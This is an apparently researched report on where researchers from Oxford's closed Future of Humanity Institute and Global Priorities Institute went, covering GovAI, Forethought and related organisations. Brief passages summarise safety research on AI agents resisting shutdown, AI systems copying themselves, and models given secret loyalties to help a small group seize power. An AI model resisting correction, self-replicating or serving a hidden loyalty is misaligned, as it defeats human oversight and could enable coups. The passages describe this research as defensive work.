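Jade Leung went into government. She was part of the FHI team around the time the programme began and was still an affiliate of GovAI when it relaunched. By November 2025, GovAI described her as the prime minister's AI adviser and the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office but returned to GovAI, where he directs policy and research. He also helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

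Others moved to think tanks. Lennart Heim joined GovAI as a three-month fellow, became a staff researcher, and had left by early 2024. In late 2025, GovAI listed him as one of its adjunct fellows and as a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Elizabeth Seger, a former GovAI research scholar, was at that time a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute in London.

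Departures like these hurt GovAI less than similar ones hurt FHI, because GovAI could replace the people it lost. It also trains many of its researchers for jobs elsewhere. It took 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 36 in 2024. For 2025 it gives two figures, 74 and 81, and the higher one matches the 125% increase it reports. By GovAI's own count, about 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, though some would presumably have found such jobs anyway.

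### Could other FHI teams have left too?

GovAI needed a fiscal sponsor, a donor and enough staff to organise the move. None of these requirements was specific to AI governance. FHI's other researchers also worked near CEA and had funding from Open Philanthropy, so a biosecurity or macrostrategy team could, in principle, have asked for the same arrangement in 2021 and registered its own charity later.

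But GovAI had several advantages. Garfinkel was ready to take over from Dafoe, and many of its collaborators were already outside Oxford. Its subject also attracted money. A paper by Dafoe and colleagues on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together, had led to a $15 million foundation. It would presumably have been harder to find donors for research on the limits of what distant civilisations could achieve, or staff willing to give up an Oxford post to do it.

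Demand for AI governance then rose sharply. In 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety, and governments that had paid little attention to the subject began asking for advice. Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. These numbers exaggerate how many people would have changed careers, because applying takes far less commitment than taking a job. FHI's staff had worried about losing the Oxford name, but GovAI received all of these applications after leaving the university, which is good evidence that it did not need the name to attract candidates.

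Demand alone would not have been enough for GovAI to grow. FHI still had researchers working on AI after 2021, and for a time it still had an AI governance team under Garfinkel. They worked on the same popular subject, in the same building, with access to some of the same donors, but FHI could not expand because the Faculty controlled its hiring. GovAI roughly doubled its staff between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, while FHI lost its last contracts. The comparison suggests that leaving the university was necessary for this growth, at least while the hiring freeze lasted. It is much weaker evidence about whether a team with a less popular subject could have survived on its own. Forethought, which became independent later, is a better test of that.

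The departure also made things worse for those who stayed. A team that leaves takes its leaders, its donors' attention and often its best administrators with it. FHI had previously hired new groups of researchers to start on new subjects, but when it lost its largest team in 2021, a hiring freeze prevented it from building another.

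## Where the Future of Humanity Institute's staff went

Apart from the AI governance team, FHI's staff mostly left one at a time, and Oxford was responsible for only some of the departures. People who left before the freeze of late 2020 did so for the ordinary reasons people leave short academic posts. Those who left between then and early 2024 were leaving an institute in decline, but many of their contracts would have run out anyway. The few who stayed until April 2024 lost their jobs because the Faculty chose not to renew their contracts.

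### Before the freeze

Many researchers spent only a short time at FHI, even while it was growing. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an unofficial chronology, has joining and leaving dates for five research fellows who arrived before 2018, and all five left in under two years. Rafaela Hillerbrand, who studied decisions under risk, stayed for 22 months from December 2006. Eric Mandelbaum, who worked between philosophy and cognitive science, stayed for 13 months, and Nick Beckstead, who worked on existential risk and long-term priorities, stayed for 17. Ben Levinstein and Simon Beard both joined in 2015 and left in 2016. These five probably make stays at FHI look shorter than they usually were, because the chronology has no leaving dates for researchers who remained, such as Sandberg, who joined in January 2006 and was still there when his entry was written in March 2018.

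Some early leavers moved elsewhere in the university. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) page on its former researchers, Rebecca Roache, who had joined in 2006 to study the ethics of human enhancement, became a research fellow at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne were working in a programme linked to FHI when they did the research behind the much-quoted claim that automation threatens 47% of jobs, and that work continued at the Oxford Martin School. In June 2016 FHI recruited Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill to start a programme on the philosophical foundations of effective altruism. Within two years they were running the Global Priorities Institute, in the same Faculty as FHI.

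AI companies were also hiring people from FHI before the freeze. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) gives the examples of Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who spent time at FHI and then helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's answers and developers use their preferences to train the system. Every major large language model now depends on this method. Leike went on to head alignment research at OpenAI and had moved to its competitor Anthropic by November 2024.

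FHI was already losing researchers to other universities, other parts of Oxford and AI companies while it was free to hire, but it withstood these losses by finding replacements.

### During the freeze

The freeze lasted about three and a half years, longer than most FHI contracts. By the earlier rough estimate, about 28 people would have left by mid-2023 even without a freeze, but FHI would normally have hired about 11 people a year to replace them. Over the whole freeze, that comes to nearly 40 people who never joined, or somewhat fewer allowing for the times when the Faculty relaxed the ban. On these figures, most of the departures were ordinary turnover, and the freeze harmed FHI mainly by keeping new people out.

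The averages don't show that FHI lost some people it would have tried hard to keep, especially the lead researchers and younger staff whom Sandberg regrets losing. It's hard to say how many of them left because of the freeze, since people rarely give it as their only reason.

The four departures with the clearest dates show how hard it is to connect individual departures with the freeze. Allan Dafoe left in 2021 for a job at DeepMind. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned that August with a letter about Bostrom's management. Tanya Singh, who had kept much of the administration going, left in June 2022 after five years, and described the institute's end to Ough as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Jan Kulveit left in 2023, some time after the university's grant procedures had stopped him from expanding his Covid forecasts, but Ough does not say whether that was why he left. Singh's departure is the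 easiest to connect with the freeze, because she would not have needed to work such long hours if the institute could have hired more administrators.

Research scholars held temporary posts. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Open Positions at FHI* describes a two-year training programme for people who had not yet started a doctorate or who wanted to change fields after one. Fin Moorhouse, a research scholar, worked alongside Toby Ord for two years and studied the governance of space and institutions that might represent future generations. Ough gives no leaving date for him, but he had probably finished by the end of 2022, like the last of the scholars. His scholarship would have ended even without the freeze, but the freeze meant he could not apply for a longer post at FHI. By 2025 he was working at Forethought, the independent research organisation in Oxford that also employs MacAskill.

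Stuart Armstrong's departure is harder to date. He joined FHI in September 2011 and contributed to its work on safely interruptible systems in a 2016 paper with DeepMind. He also wrote a paper with researchers elsewhere on "corrigibility", which means that a system does not resist correction. He then co-founded a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI, and became its chief mathematician. He probably left FHI during the freeze, because Ough does not name him among the senior researchers who stayed until the end.

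Armstrong could have had good reasons to start a company even if FHI had been thriving. A company can raise investment, pay engineers what they would earn elsewhere and build products, and a philosophy faculty is badly suited to these things. His case is weak evidence that Oxford drove him out, but it fits the pattern of FHI's researchers continuing to work on the same subject after they left.

Owain Evans and Robert Long each led work at FHI that has since become more prominent. Evans came in 2015 as a postdoctoral researcher, with a grant to study how a machine might infer what people value. He later worked on having a human overseer step in when a system that learns by trial and error is about to do something dangerous. He and two research scholars also produced a test of whether language models answer truthfully, which major developers were still using in 2025. Long ran the programme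 on digital minds in FHI's last years. He and Patrick Butlin led a 2023 paper that proposed checking AI systems against each of the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Ough says that people outside FHI now take the moral status of AI systems more seriously. Neither Sandberg nor Ough says when Evans or Long left FHI or names a later employer for either man.

The available sources contain even less about the biosecurity team. Piers Millett joined as a senior research fellow in August 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave $115,652 for his work the next month. Gregory Lewis received £15,000 in 2017 from a fund for effective altruists to work with FHI on biological risks. Lewis and his colleague Cassidy Nelson both presented their research to Parliament. All three were still working on biological risks in 2021, when they wrote a report with Ord on how Britain could become more resilient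 to extreme risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an organisation outside the university, published it.

By then the team had an unusually strong record. It had warned colleagues about the coronavirus in early 2020, before the first lockdown. Jan Brauner was lead author, and Kulveit a co-author, of a study of government measures against Covid that, according to Sandberg, became one of the ten most cited papers in the history of *Science*. Yet neither Sandberg nor Ough mentions a biosecurity equivalent of GovAI. The team seems to have broken up, though its members may well have found good posts individually.

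### The staff who stayed to the end

The case for blaming the university for departures is strongest for the people who were still at FHI in late 2023. Sandberg, Ord and Eric Drexler had stayed through several rounds of short contracts, and nothing suggests that they were about to leave by choice.

Ord has changed employers but stayed in the city. According to Ough, he was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School in November 2024, having left the Faculty of Philosophy but not the university. By 2025 Ough listed him with Moorhouse and MacAskill at Forethought, which is outside the university.

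Ord's interests have changed with his jobs, though less abruptly than his change of employer suggests. At FHI he wrote about the limits of the reachable universe and how to compare possible futures for humanity. But in 2022 he also wrote a paper for GovAI that drew lessons for AI from the development of the atomic bomb, which is close to the work he was doing two years later.

Sandberg left Oxford for Stockholm, where he had taken his doctorate in computational neuroscience, and joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new independent institute there. In FHI's last years he had been expanding a programme called Grand Futures, which used physics and game theory to work out the most that an advanced civilisation could ever achieve. He was still finishing a very long book on the subject in 2025. Ough expected Mimir to give him much the same freedom he had at FHI.

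This kind of research seemed least likely to survive outside Oxford because it has few obvious donors. Sandberg's move shows that at least one institute would pay for it. But he had 18 years at FHI and a public reputation from his many appearances on British radio and television. A junior researcher with the same interests could not count on a similar offer.

Drexler continues to work on AI governance and strategy, but Ough does not name an employer. His main contribution to the subject at FHI was *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which questioned the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. He argued that people could get most of the benefits from a large collection of specialised AI services, each doing a limited task. These services would be more useful to companies and would avoid some of the dangers of an agent. This kind of work needs hardly any equipment,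 so Drexler could continue without an institute more easily than a team running experiments could.

Lewis Hammond was much earlier in his career than the other three when the institute closed. He told Ough that he looks back on FHI mainly with gratitude. Ough does not say where Hammond went next.

Bostrom, the other person certain to have been there at the end, now has a new organisation called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

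The last staff disagreed somewhat about how much the break-up mattered. Ord said at FHI's wake that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was okay, since the organisations it had inspired were doing well. Sandberg told Ough that small groups of people thinking intensely together have often produced breakthroughs, and gave the cafés of 1920s Vienna and the laboratory at Los Alamos as examples. He did not claim that FHI was their equal, but he thought the world would do better with more places like it. Someone has proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California.

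If Sandberg is right, a list of good new jobs understates the loss. The researchers at Littlegate House shared a lunch table and a wall of whiteboards, and people from unrelated fields wrote papers together. Ord, Sandberg and Drexler wrote one on why humanity has found no sign of alien civilisations. Former colleagues can still collaborate by email, but they are much less likely to start a paper after a chance meeting at a whiteboard.

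### Employers and places

The table covers the last two groups. It includes the people whose departures are mentioned above, except Evans, Long and the biosecurity researchers, and adds two more members of the AI governance team. The date in brackets is when each post was last reported, and the place is the employer's main office.

| Person | Role at FHI | Left | Latest known post | Type of employer | Place |
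|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Head of AI governance | 2021 | DeepMind (2024) | AI company | London |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher | After October 2021 | Director of GovAI (2025) | Independent body | London |
| Jade Leung | AI governance researcher | No date | AI Security Institute (2025) | Government | London |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Head of the Research Scholars Programme | 2021 | Not named | | |
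| Tanya Singh | Operations | 2022 | Not named | | |
| Jan Kulveit | Researcher, Covid forecasting | 2023 | Not named | | |
| Fin Moorhouse | Research scholar | No date, probably by 2022 | Forethought (2025) | Independent body | Oxford |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher | No date, probably during the freeze | Co-founder of an AI safety company (2025) | Start-up | Not named |
| Toby Ord | Senior researcher | 2024 | Forethought (2025) | Independent body | Oxford |
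| Anders Sandberg | Senior researcher | 2024 | Mimir Center (2025) | Independent body | Stockholm |
| Eric Drexler | Senior researcher | 2024 | Still working on AI strategy (2025), employer not named | | |
| Lewis Hammond | AI researcher | 2024 | Not named | | |
| Nick Bostrom | Director | 2024 | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Independent body | Not counted |

Eight of these 13 people have a known employer. Five work for independent bodies, and the other three for an AI company, a government institute and a start-up. None of the eight was last known to work for a university, although Ord still did in November 2024. Adding Evans, Long, Lewis, Nelson and Millett brings the total to 18 people. Ten of the 18 have no later employer listed in either Sandberg's history or Ough's accounts.

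Three of the eight work for organisations whose main office is in London, two are in Oxford and one is in Stockholm. Ough's accounts don't give a location for Armstrong's company. Bostrom is hard to assign to one city because, even as FHI's director, he spent half of each year with his wife and son, and his wife worked in Montreal.

Almost everyone in this small group left the university, but the only ones known to have moved to London are three people from the AI governance team. Garfinkel did not move there when he left FHI, because GovAI stayed in Oxford until April 2025. This makes sense, because people who advise ministers or AI companies have a reason to be near them, whereas someone can write about the far future from Oxford or Stockholm.

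### The people missing from the count

The eight people whose destinations are known are equal to about a fifth of the 40 staff FHI had at its peak, and they are not representative. Journalists follow Bostrom and Ord because they have written well-known books, while an administrator or a research scholar can change jobs without anybody outside the field noticing. Sandberg says that the junior researchers "have gone on to great things", but doesn't list them or give a number.

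Ough writes that dozens of former FHI people work at leading AI companies, think tanks and related government agencies. The table has only two people in an AI company or a government institute. Even allowing for those who left before 2020, whom the table doesn't cover, it must omit many who went to such places.

It is also unclear who should count as staff. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised summer fellowships of six to eight weeks, three-month fellowships in AI governance, and visits lasting from a few days to a year. It also funded doctoral students, who had other departments and supervisors. Someone who spent one summer at FHI in 2019 and now works at an AI company could fairly call themselves an alumnus, but their career is weak evidence of what happened when Oxford closed the institute. Ough's "dozens" may include many such people.

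Some people also have more than one affiliation. The table counts each person once, by what appears to be their main job, so it omits Ord's seat on GovAI's board and the years when Dafoe advised GovAI while working for DeepMind. Seb Farquhar, who once led a joint project of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and is also an associate member of a machine-learning group at Oxford. Counting him only under DeepMind would omit his continuing link with Oxford, but counting him under both would suggest that the university had kept a researcher whose main job is elsewhere.

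The dates matter too, because people in this field change jobs often. Ord moved from a university post to an independent one between Ough's article of November 2024 and his book of 2025, so the table would have been different a year earlier. It also covers so few people that small changes would reverse the ranking. If five of the ten people without a named employer had joined AI companies, those companies would overtake independent bodies as the most common destination.

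## The end of the Global Priorities Institute and where its researchers went

GPI closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a public reason. FHI left a long final report and several frank interviews, but GPI left little more than a web page with a short history and a list of publications. Its researchers also took different paths from FHI's. Most of the GPI researchers whose later jobs are known still work at universities, though usually not Oxford.

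### A closure without a public reason

On its farewell page, the Global Priorities Institute gave the date of the closure and predicted that "a community of interested researchers" would continue many threads of its work. It invited readers to join a mailing list about any later projects with the same mission. No explanation from the university, GPI's directors or its funders is known. FHI's troubles can't be assumed to explain GPI's closure, because nobody has reported a hiring freeze at GPI, a quarrel with the Faculty or an investigation of its director.

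GPI had trouble keeping a director. Greaves stepped down in 2022, and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who ran the economics side, filled in until Vivalt took over. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and would return to teach that autumn. She later resigned for personal reasons, apparently late in 2024, and expected the philosopher Adam Bales to become acting director.

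Under Vivalt, the Global Priorities Institute's leadership team included John Firth as acting assistant director for economics, but he too had left by the time of GPI's last known staff list. The leadership then consisted of two philosophers, Bales and Andreas Mogensen, and the most senior economists on the staff were two postdoctoral fellows. An institute in that position would find it hard to raise money or plan beyond its existing contracts. This may have contributed to the closure, but nobody involved has said so.

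### The money

Open Philanthropy's first large grant to GPI, the £2.4 million that Good Ventures lists, apparently dates from early 2018 and covered five years. Open Philanthropy gave more in August 2022, as that grant was nearing its end, and another £2,065,000 for operating costs in February 2023. It then made two grants totalling £2,395,000, apparently in October 2023. Part of this money went to the university and part went through Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity Open Philanthropy had also used to support FHI's administration.

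The 2023 grants totalled £4.46 million, nearly twice the original five-year award. Spread over the roughly 30 months from February 2023 to the closure, that is about £1.8 million a year. An institute with 16 researchers and a small office staff could easily spend that much, so the money may have run out in 2025. GPI may also have closed with funds left, because it had other donors and some grants pay for work years later.

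In 2024 somebody publicly asked Vivalt whether GPI was short of money. Open Philanthropy had announced no new grant for about a year, GPI had not run its fellowship for graduate students, and it seemed to have stopped hiring postdocs. Vivalt conceded that funding was harder to get than before, but said the question was misleading. GPI had other funders, and the dates on Open Philanthropy's website did not match when GPI applied for or received the money. GPI had skipped the fellowship mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time and most of the benefit came from a few of the best participants.

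Vivalt, GPI's director, acknowledged tighter funding, but no funder is known to have withdrawn. She was answering a question about the research agenda months before the closure, and said nothing to suggest that GPI was about to shut.

Vivalt did describe a strategy that made the Oxford institute less central. GPI's groups in economics and psychology were deliberately small, and she expected academics at other universities to do most of the work in those fields, with GPI supplying ideas, workshops and contacts. She argued that academics are tied to their own universities, so a successful field will end up spread among many of them. Dispersal was therefore an achievement to some extent. But a network of that kind still needs somebody to organise the workshops, and Vivalt was describing what GPI would do next.

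### What the closure implies about FHI

In November 2024, Ough cited GPI as a comparable organisation that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, but GPI closed within nine months. Its survival had supported the view that FHI was to blame for its own closure. GPI's closure weakens that view, because GPI published in the right journals and had no known feud with the Faculty.

In June 2022 the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page listed 16 researchers, including those in the leadership. A later version of the page, from after Vivalt's departure, also listed 16, but nine of the original group had left the staff and nine others had joined. GPI lost more than half of its researchers in two or three years but stayed the same size because it could replace them. The same turnover would have shrunk FHI badly, because it was under a hiring freeze for the first part of this period and closed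 before the end of it.

The Faculty therefore allowed GPI to do what it was stopping FHI from doing. Something about FHI must explain the difference, though not necessarily its conduct. GPI's later closure doesn't change this, because it came years after the freeze began and may have had an unrelated cause, such as a lack of money or failure to find a director. In that case, FHI is the only one of the two that the Faculty is known to have forced to close. If the Faculty also forced GPI to close, better conduct might only have delayed FHI's end.

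### The philosophers

Greaves is the only former GPI researcher known to have kept a senior post at Oxford, where she is a professor of philosophy. She also has a position at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She stepped down as GPI's director three years before it closed, so the closure did not lead her to change university or city.

Where Mogensen went is less clear. According to his Oxford profile, he was a fellow of All Souls College and then, from 2015 to 2021, an associate professor in the Faculty, so he had held an ordinary academic post at Oxford as well as a donor-funded one. In May 2026, ten months after GPI closed, the profile still listed his job there, so it doesn't show whether he has found another.

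Bales also held a research fellowship at Reuben College, recorded in the college's *Adam Bales*. Oxford's colleges make their own appointments, so in principle he could have kept it when GPI closed, but such fellowships often accompany a university job and don't replace its salary. No later post has been found for Bales or for Teruji Thomas, who appears on both staff lists as a senior research fellow.

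Elliott Thornley was a research scholar at GPI in 2022 and then a postdoctoral fellow there. The Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* now lists him as a postdoctoral associate at MIT. He works on the shutdown problem, which is how to ensure that a powerful AI agent never resists being switched off. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer one way of spending ten minutes to another, but it would have no preference between running for ten minutes and running for an hour. He hopes it would then have no reason to resist being switched off after ten minutes.

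Thornley has left both the university and the city, but he still works with people he knew there. In June 2026 he and MacAskill, who is now at Forethought in Oxford, published an article on risk-averse AI systems (Forethought, *Elliott Thornley*). Thornley's forum profile (*Elliott Thornley*) lists a November 2025 proposal by Bradford Saad for preventing AI systems from copying themselves, so the two apparently wrote it together. Saad, formerly a senior research fellow at GPI, was evidently still doing research four months after it closed, but his new employer is not known.

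Patrick Butlin, who led the 2023 paper on AI consciousness with FHI's Robert Long, probably left before the closure. The Global Priorities Institute marks him as staff in its list of publications, but he is on neither its June 2022 staff list nor the later one. He must have joined after the first list and left before the second, unless the institute omitted him from the second. It is not known where he went.

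Three other philosophers moved before GPI closed. Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad became assistant professors at Vanderbilt University, and Christian Tarsney became a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. All three were on GPI's staff in June 2022 and had their new posts by the time of the later list. They remained GPI affiliates, and Barrett and Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves, who was still at Oxford when it came out.

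### The economists and the psychologist

GPI borrowed several of its economists from other universities, so they didn't depend on it for an academic job. Vivalt mentions Julian Jamison, on leave from Exeter, and Mattie Toma, visiting from Warwick Business School, as colleagues. Both were back at their home universities by the time of the later staff list. Vivalt presumably returned to Toronto, but her account of her plans doesn't cover what she did after resigning.

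Philip Trammell was also only loosely attached to GPI. He was a research scholar and an affiliate in 2022, and wrote on economic growth under advanced AI and on whether philanthropists should give now or invest and give later. He had moved to Stanford before GPI closed. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who had been on the staff since 2018, left the university for Open Philanthropy, GPI's largest known funder. He leads research there on which causes should get money, which was also GPI's central question.

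The psychologist Lucius Caviola's move matches the dates of the closure more closely than any of the economists' moves. He was a senior research fellow at GPI from 2023 to 2025 and is now an assistant professor in the social science of AI at Cambridge. He studies how people will respond to AI systems that may have minds. FHI had taken up this subject in its last years and GPI had developed it, and Caviola had already worked on it at GPI with Saad. At Cambridge, he also directs the research initiative Cambridge Digital Minds and runs a master's course on the ethics of AI.

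The table covers people who were on GPI's research staff at some point, and leaves out the borrowed economists and Trammell.

| Researcher | Discipline | Left GPI's staff | Latest known post | Type of employer | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilary Greaves | Philosophy | Before the closure | University of Oxford | University | Oxford |
| Jacob Barrett | Philosophy | Before the closure | Vanderbilt | University | United States |
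| David Thorstad | Philosophy | Before the closure | Vanderbilt | University | United States |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | Before the closure | University of Texas at Austin | University | United States |
| Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan | Economics | Before the closure | Open Philanthropy | Grantmaker | Not named |
| Elliott Thornley | Philosophy | Around the closure | MIT | University | United States |
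| Lucius Caviola | Psychology | 2025 | University of Cambridge | University | Cambridge |
| William MacAskill | Philosophy | By 2025 | Forethought | Independent body | Oxford |

Only the last three could have moved because of the closure, and even they may have had other reasons. Thornley's postdoctoral contract would have ended anyway, and Caviola's new job is more senior than a research fellowship. It is not known where the other 13 researchers on GPI's later staff list went. They include Bales, Mogensen, Thomas, Saad and three of the economists' predoctoral fellows.

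### Whether conventional publishing helped

Six of the eight people in the table work at universities. Of FHI's eight former staff with a known employer, only Ord is known to have taken another university post. Ough placed him at the Oxford Martin School in November 2024, though he was at Forethought by 2025. GPI had encouraged its researchers to write for academic journals, which probably helped them get university jobs, because a hiring committee can judge a journal article much more easily than an internal memo or an unpublished idea. Thorstad, for instance, published in *Ethics*, *Philosophy and Public Affairs* and *Philosophical Studies*.

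GPI and FHI hired different kinds of people. GPI's philosophers had mostly trained for academic careers and would have applied for academic jobs wherever they worked. FHI looked for people who didn't fit well in university departments, and many of them had skills that AI companies would pay for. Even if the two institutes had published identical work, FHI's staff might have gone to companies and GPI's to universities.

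The sources also make the difference look larger than it is. Barrett, Thorstad and Tarsney are easy to trace because GPI listed them as affiliates, a title it mainly gave to academics at other institutions. A philosopher who left for an AI company would probably no longer have been listed. Hayden Wilkinson published six articles in six different journals between 2022 and 2024, a strong record for a young philosopher, and he may well have an excellent job, but he is among the 13 whose destinations are unknown.

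The subject of the research probably mattered too. Thornley and Caviola, the two people known to have found university posts around the time of the closure, both work on AI. Barrett, who works on political philosophy, and Tarsney, who works on decision theory, got posts without specialising in AI, but they moved earlier. Thornley's new post is another temporary one, so he will have to look for a job again.

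### The predoctoral placements

GPI's economics programme for graduates who had not yet started a doctorate provides a larger sample. The Global Priorities Institute lists 14 placements for its alumni:

| Place | Institutions | Placements |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chicago (2), Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT Sloan | 9 |
| London | London School of Economics (LSE) | 2 |
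| Oxford | University of Oxford | 1 |
| Continental Europe | Toulouse School of Economics, Zurich | 2 |

These placements accumulated over the life of the programme, so the closure did not cause them. Predoctoral posts are meant to lead elsewhere, usually to a doctorate, and many of the leading economics departments are American. Chicago and MIT are good placements by the ordinary standards of the profession. However, GPI does not say how many people took part in total, so the success rate is unknown.

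The placements also show that GPI's economics programme did little to build up a group in Oxford. Only one of the 14 was there, at a time when the institute was still open and recruiting. The two at LSE are the only known moves from GPI to London, and both were young economists joining an established university rather than one of the city's newer AI safety organisations.

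## Forethought and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative

William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, the best-known founders of GPI and FHI, both left the University of Oxford for small independent organizations. MacAskill went to Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that had 14 staff in November 2026. Bostrom went to the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which keeps a low profile and has only one other person publicly connected with it.

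### Two organisations called Forethought

MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024 and announced it in 2025. According to its launch post, Forethought is an AI macrostrategy group that grew out of many shared documents and a series of seminars. It studies how humanity should manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. It is a non-profit company funded by donations from private individuals, according to its *About us* page.

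Forethought shares its name with the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, MacAskill's earlier charity in Trajan House, which ran from 2018 to 2024. The Foundation supported work at other universities, whereas Forethought pays its own researchers and concentrates on AI. The founders built the new organisation out of the old one to get its operations going. They considered about 500 other names, liked none of them better, and apologised for keeping the old one. A 2021 fellowship from "Forethought" therefore came from the Foundation, not the present group.

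Before he joined Forethought, MacAskill was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*. Such jobs are normally among the more secure in academia, although a donor's gift had paid for his post at GPI. He helped to start Forethought about a year before GPI closed, so the closure cannot explain the move unless he expected it. He left the university for Forethought, which is also based in the city of Oxford.

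### The staff

Forethought planned to stay small and to hire from the few people with the best records on hard questions about the future of AI. It wasn't actively hiring at its launch, but around the end of 2025 it was assessing applicants and expected to take on at least three researchers. By November 2026 nine of its 14 staff held research posts, and the other five ran the organisation or worked on getting people to act on its research.

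MacAskill is the only person traced from the closed institutes who works at Forethought. He is one of eight GPI researchers with a known later job, and none of the 18 people traced from FHI works there. The true number may be higher, because both institutes had many less prominent staff and neither list covers people who came from Open Philanthropy. Even so, Forethought put together a new team, whereas GovAI was a spin-out.

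Ough placed Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse at Forethought in 2025, but neither is among the 14 staff. They may have left the staff since, or they may always have been among Forethought's affiliates or fellows. Moorhouse was still writing with MacAskill in March 2026. If Ord was only ever an affiliate, his main job may still be at the Oxford Martin School, in which case he never left the university.

Forethought is an Oxford company, but its team page does not list where anyone works, so the people in its 14 jobs may not all be in Oxford.

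### A century of progress in a decade

On the day it launched, Forethought published "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", which sets out the reasoning behind much of its later work. The number of human researchers now limits the speed of science, and each one takes decades to raise and train. If AI systems could do the same work, companies could add researchers by running more copies, and those researchers could help design better AI. The world might then see a century of technological progress in ten years, while parliaments and courts still worked at their usual pace. They would have one year to respond to a problem that would once have given them ten. The new technologies might include weapons of mass destruction, automated armies and digital beings with a claim to rights. Forethought concludes that people should prepare for all of these now, as well as for misalignment, the danger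 that AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended.

Forethought partly agrees with the objection that such capable AI could solve these problems itself. Another of its early papers, "AI Tools for Existential Security", calls for much more investment in AI that helps people reason and coordinate. But leaving problems to AI only works if they can wait. People have to decide who controls the systems, for example, before anyone can safely rely on their advice.

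The argument also depends on how strongly progress in AI speeds up further progress. Davidson and Daniel Eth examined this in "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (March 2025). In their model, the answer depends on the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done on it doubles. Each round of improvement takes less time than the last if the return is above 1, and the process slows down if it is below 1.

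A reader called Serhat challenged this in a comment on Forethought's fundraising page on Manifund, a funding platform. He pointed out that the paper's estimates for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold. Doubling the total research makes software about 1.7 times better at 0.8 and more than five times better at 2.4. He also objected that the paper used the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort and extended past trends into a very different future.

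These are fair criticisms of anyone who treats the paper as a forecast. They are weaker objections to the claim that an explosion is plausible enough to prepare for, since most of the range lies above 1. A return below 1 wouldn't rule out rapid progress either, because companies could still buy more chips.

### AI-enabled coups

Three of the people who endorsed Forethought to donors mentioned its work on AI-enabled coups. The main report, subtitled "How a small group could use AI to seize power", starts from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone. Plotters need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and they fail if enough of those people refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need the people. A developer might also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it served a government normally for years and then helped one person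 take power. In such a coup the AI does exactly what its controllers want, so solving misalignment would not prevent it and might make it easier.

Forethought's proposed remedies include auditing models for secret loyalties and securing computer systems against tampering as well as theft. Serhat asked how anyone could test whether such safeguards reduce the risk, and what evidence there was that coups of this kind are likely compared with other threats. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and it would be foolish to wait for some. The report can make a good case that the danger exists and that cheap precautions are worthwhile, but it is much less useful to a donor choosing between preventing coups and preventing pandemics.

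The evidence for the influence of Forethought's research is mixed. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, the careers charity 80,000 Hours called the research one of the main influences on its new ranking of world problems, in which extreme concentration of power comes second. But MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so it was likely to be sympathetic. Stronger evidence comes from the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez, who wrote on Manifund that Forethought's work had led him and some of his collaborators into research areas they had not previously considered or prioritised. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also recommended a grant, though he said he had not engaged much with the research himself and was relying largely on people he respected.

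### A "spiritual successor"?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, called Forethought basically a spiritual successor to FHI and to Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which had studied similarly broad questions for the grantmaker. Forethought's donations page quotes him, including his remark that he would probably want to work at Forethought himself. The founders had already named the same two groups as their inspiration. They did not mention GPI, which was still open when they launched, but the donations page now lists it among the organisations that no longer exist.

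Forethought resembles FHI most in how it works. It wants to take up plausible and important ideas even if they seem strange, and it encourages senior researchers to follow their own judgement and publish freely. One failure it fears is missing "crucial considerations", Bostrom's old term. Some subjects have also carried over. FHI had a programme on digital minds, and Forethought works on the rights of digital beings. Moorhouse studied the governance of space at FHI, and Forethought planned to look into space policy in 2026.

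Forethought covers much less ground than FHI did, however. FHI had teams for biosecurity and technical AI safety, and Forethought doesn't list a team for either. Forethought also began with a firm view of how soon AI would advance. Its founders thought in 2025 that AI would most likely be doing most AI research within two to eight years, and they chose their topics accordingly. FHI took about ten years to make AI its main subject.

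FHI's founding argument was that extinction would forfeit everything, so safety should come first. Forethought argued in its August 2025 essay series "Better Futures" that reaching a near-best future might be even more important than avoiding catastrophe.

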